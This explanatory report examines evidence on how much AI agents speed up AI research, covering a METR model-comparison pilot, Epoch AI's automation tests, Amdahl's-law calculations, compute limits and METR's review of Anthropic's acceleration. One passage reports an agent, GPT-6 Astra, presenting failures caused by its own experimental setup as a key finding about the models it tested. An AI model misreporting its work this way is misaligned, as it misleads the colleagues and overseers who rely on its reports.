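METR's latest pilot avoids the refusals by giving every participant an AI model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), dated November 30, randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of $8/4.4\approx1.8$.

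This design compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI. The task was also verifiable by timing a script. On a project where people spend much of their time deciding what to test, a better coding model might save a smaller share of the work. The design is still clearly better than polls, and researchers could use it with an open question if they found a fair way to grade the answers.

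### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI grades agents by the standard it sets for its own employees. The tasks in its Automation Reports come from regular work such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to an agent.

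An agent that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because it may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, and someone still has to find and fix its mistakes. In a pilot experiment that ran without crashing, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which would have misled a colleague who trusted the report.

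The agents did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. Even the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did not meet the employee standard when Hong tested them in November.

These results come from one small organization, and its scores understate some of the agents' progress. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI has now partly automated that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that agents have mastered, the average score could stay well below 100% while agents take over more of the work.

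### How much faster does the whole project get?

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job becomes faster. If a fraction $f$ of the original time becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and agents do 60 hours of that work 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.6 hours, but the other 40 hours remain, so the project takes 40.6 hours. That is about 2.5 times faster, and the project would still take 40 hours if the agents were infinitely fast.

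| Share of the original time that agents speed up | That part becomes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once agents are fast, the share of work they can take over matters much more than further gains in speed. Time spent checking their work also reduces the speed-up. If the 100-hour project needed 10 extra hours of review, it would take 50.6 hours, and the speed-up would fall to about twofold.

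### Are judgement and computing power the slow part?

OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to limit future progress. Anthropic has already run into such limits. Its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and they have far more ideas than they can pursue. If choosing between ideas takes 40% of the time, faster coding can speed up the work by a factor of 2.5 at most.

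Anthropic nevertheless agrees with Clark, who co-wrote its account, that fast, methodical engineering is enough to speed up progress greatly. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work. If setting direction took 5% of the original time, work could speed up by at most a factor of 20. But that calculation leaves out the time people spend waiting for experiments.

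METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses Anthropic's code figures to argue that coding agents alone have more than doubled what its researchers get done. If coding used to take half of their time and every result still needed the same amount of code, faster coding could at most double their code output, because the other half of their work would take as long as before. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, so either they are using extra code in place of other work, for instance by trying several ideas instead of thinking longer about which one to try, or much of the new code is less useful.

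In one common economic model, output is proportional to the amount of useful code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is one half, eight times as much code gives $\sqrt{8}\approx2.8$ times the output. If half of that code is worthless, the factor falls to $\sqrt{4}=2$. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the modeling assumptions and the conclusion. A commenter on Kwa's note cautions that in product development, agents let a team test more ideas at lower cost, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

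Computing power separately limits how much agents can speed up research. Suppose the optimizer comparison takes ten days: four for coding and analysis, five for training runs and one for decisions. If agents make the coding and analysis 100 times faster, the project still takes about six days. If they also make the training code twice as efficient, the training runs take half as long and the project takes about three and a half days, just over a third of the original time. Anthropic's argument is strongest here, because agents are best at tasks like making code efficient.

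Processors freed this way would probably not stay idle. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% within a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments to run, as one would expect if a shortage of computing power were limiting their research.

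Anthropic suggests that models could eventually acquire research taste, or judgement about which directions to pursue, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked. But this skill is hard to train. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm.

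The best evidence on the combined effect of these forces comes from METR's August to October 2026 review of Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of verifiable tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

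This shows that slow human judgement does not cancel out the gains from fast engineering, at least for progress on verifiable tasks. But it is well below the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported in March. Either their estimate was too high, or other limits kept much of the extra output from turning into better models.

But the estimate is sensitive to METR's choices, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But according to EconoTimes, METR also found that AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks independently. Outsiders can't fully check these judgements, because METR's *Independent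 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help competitors speed up their own work.
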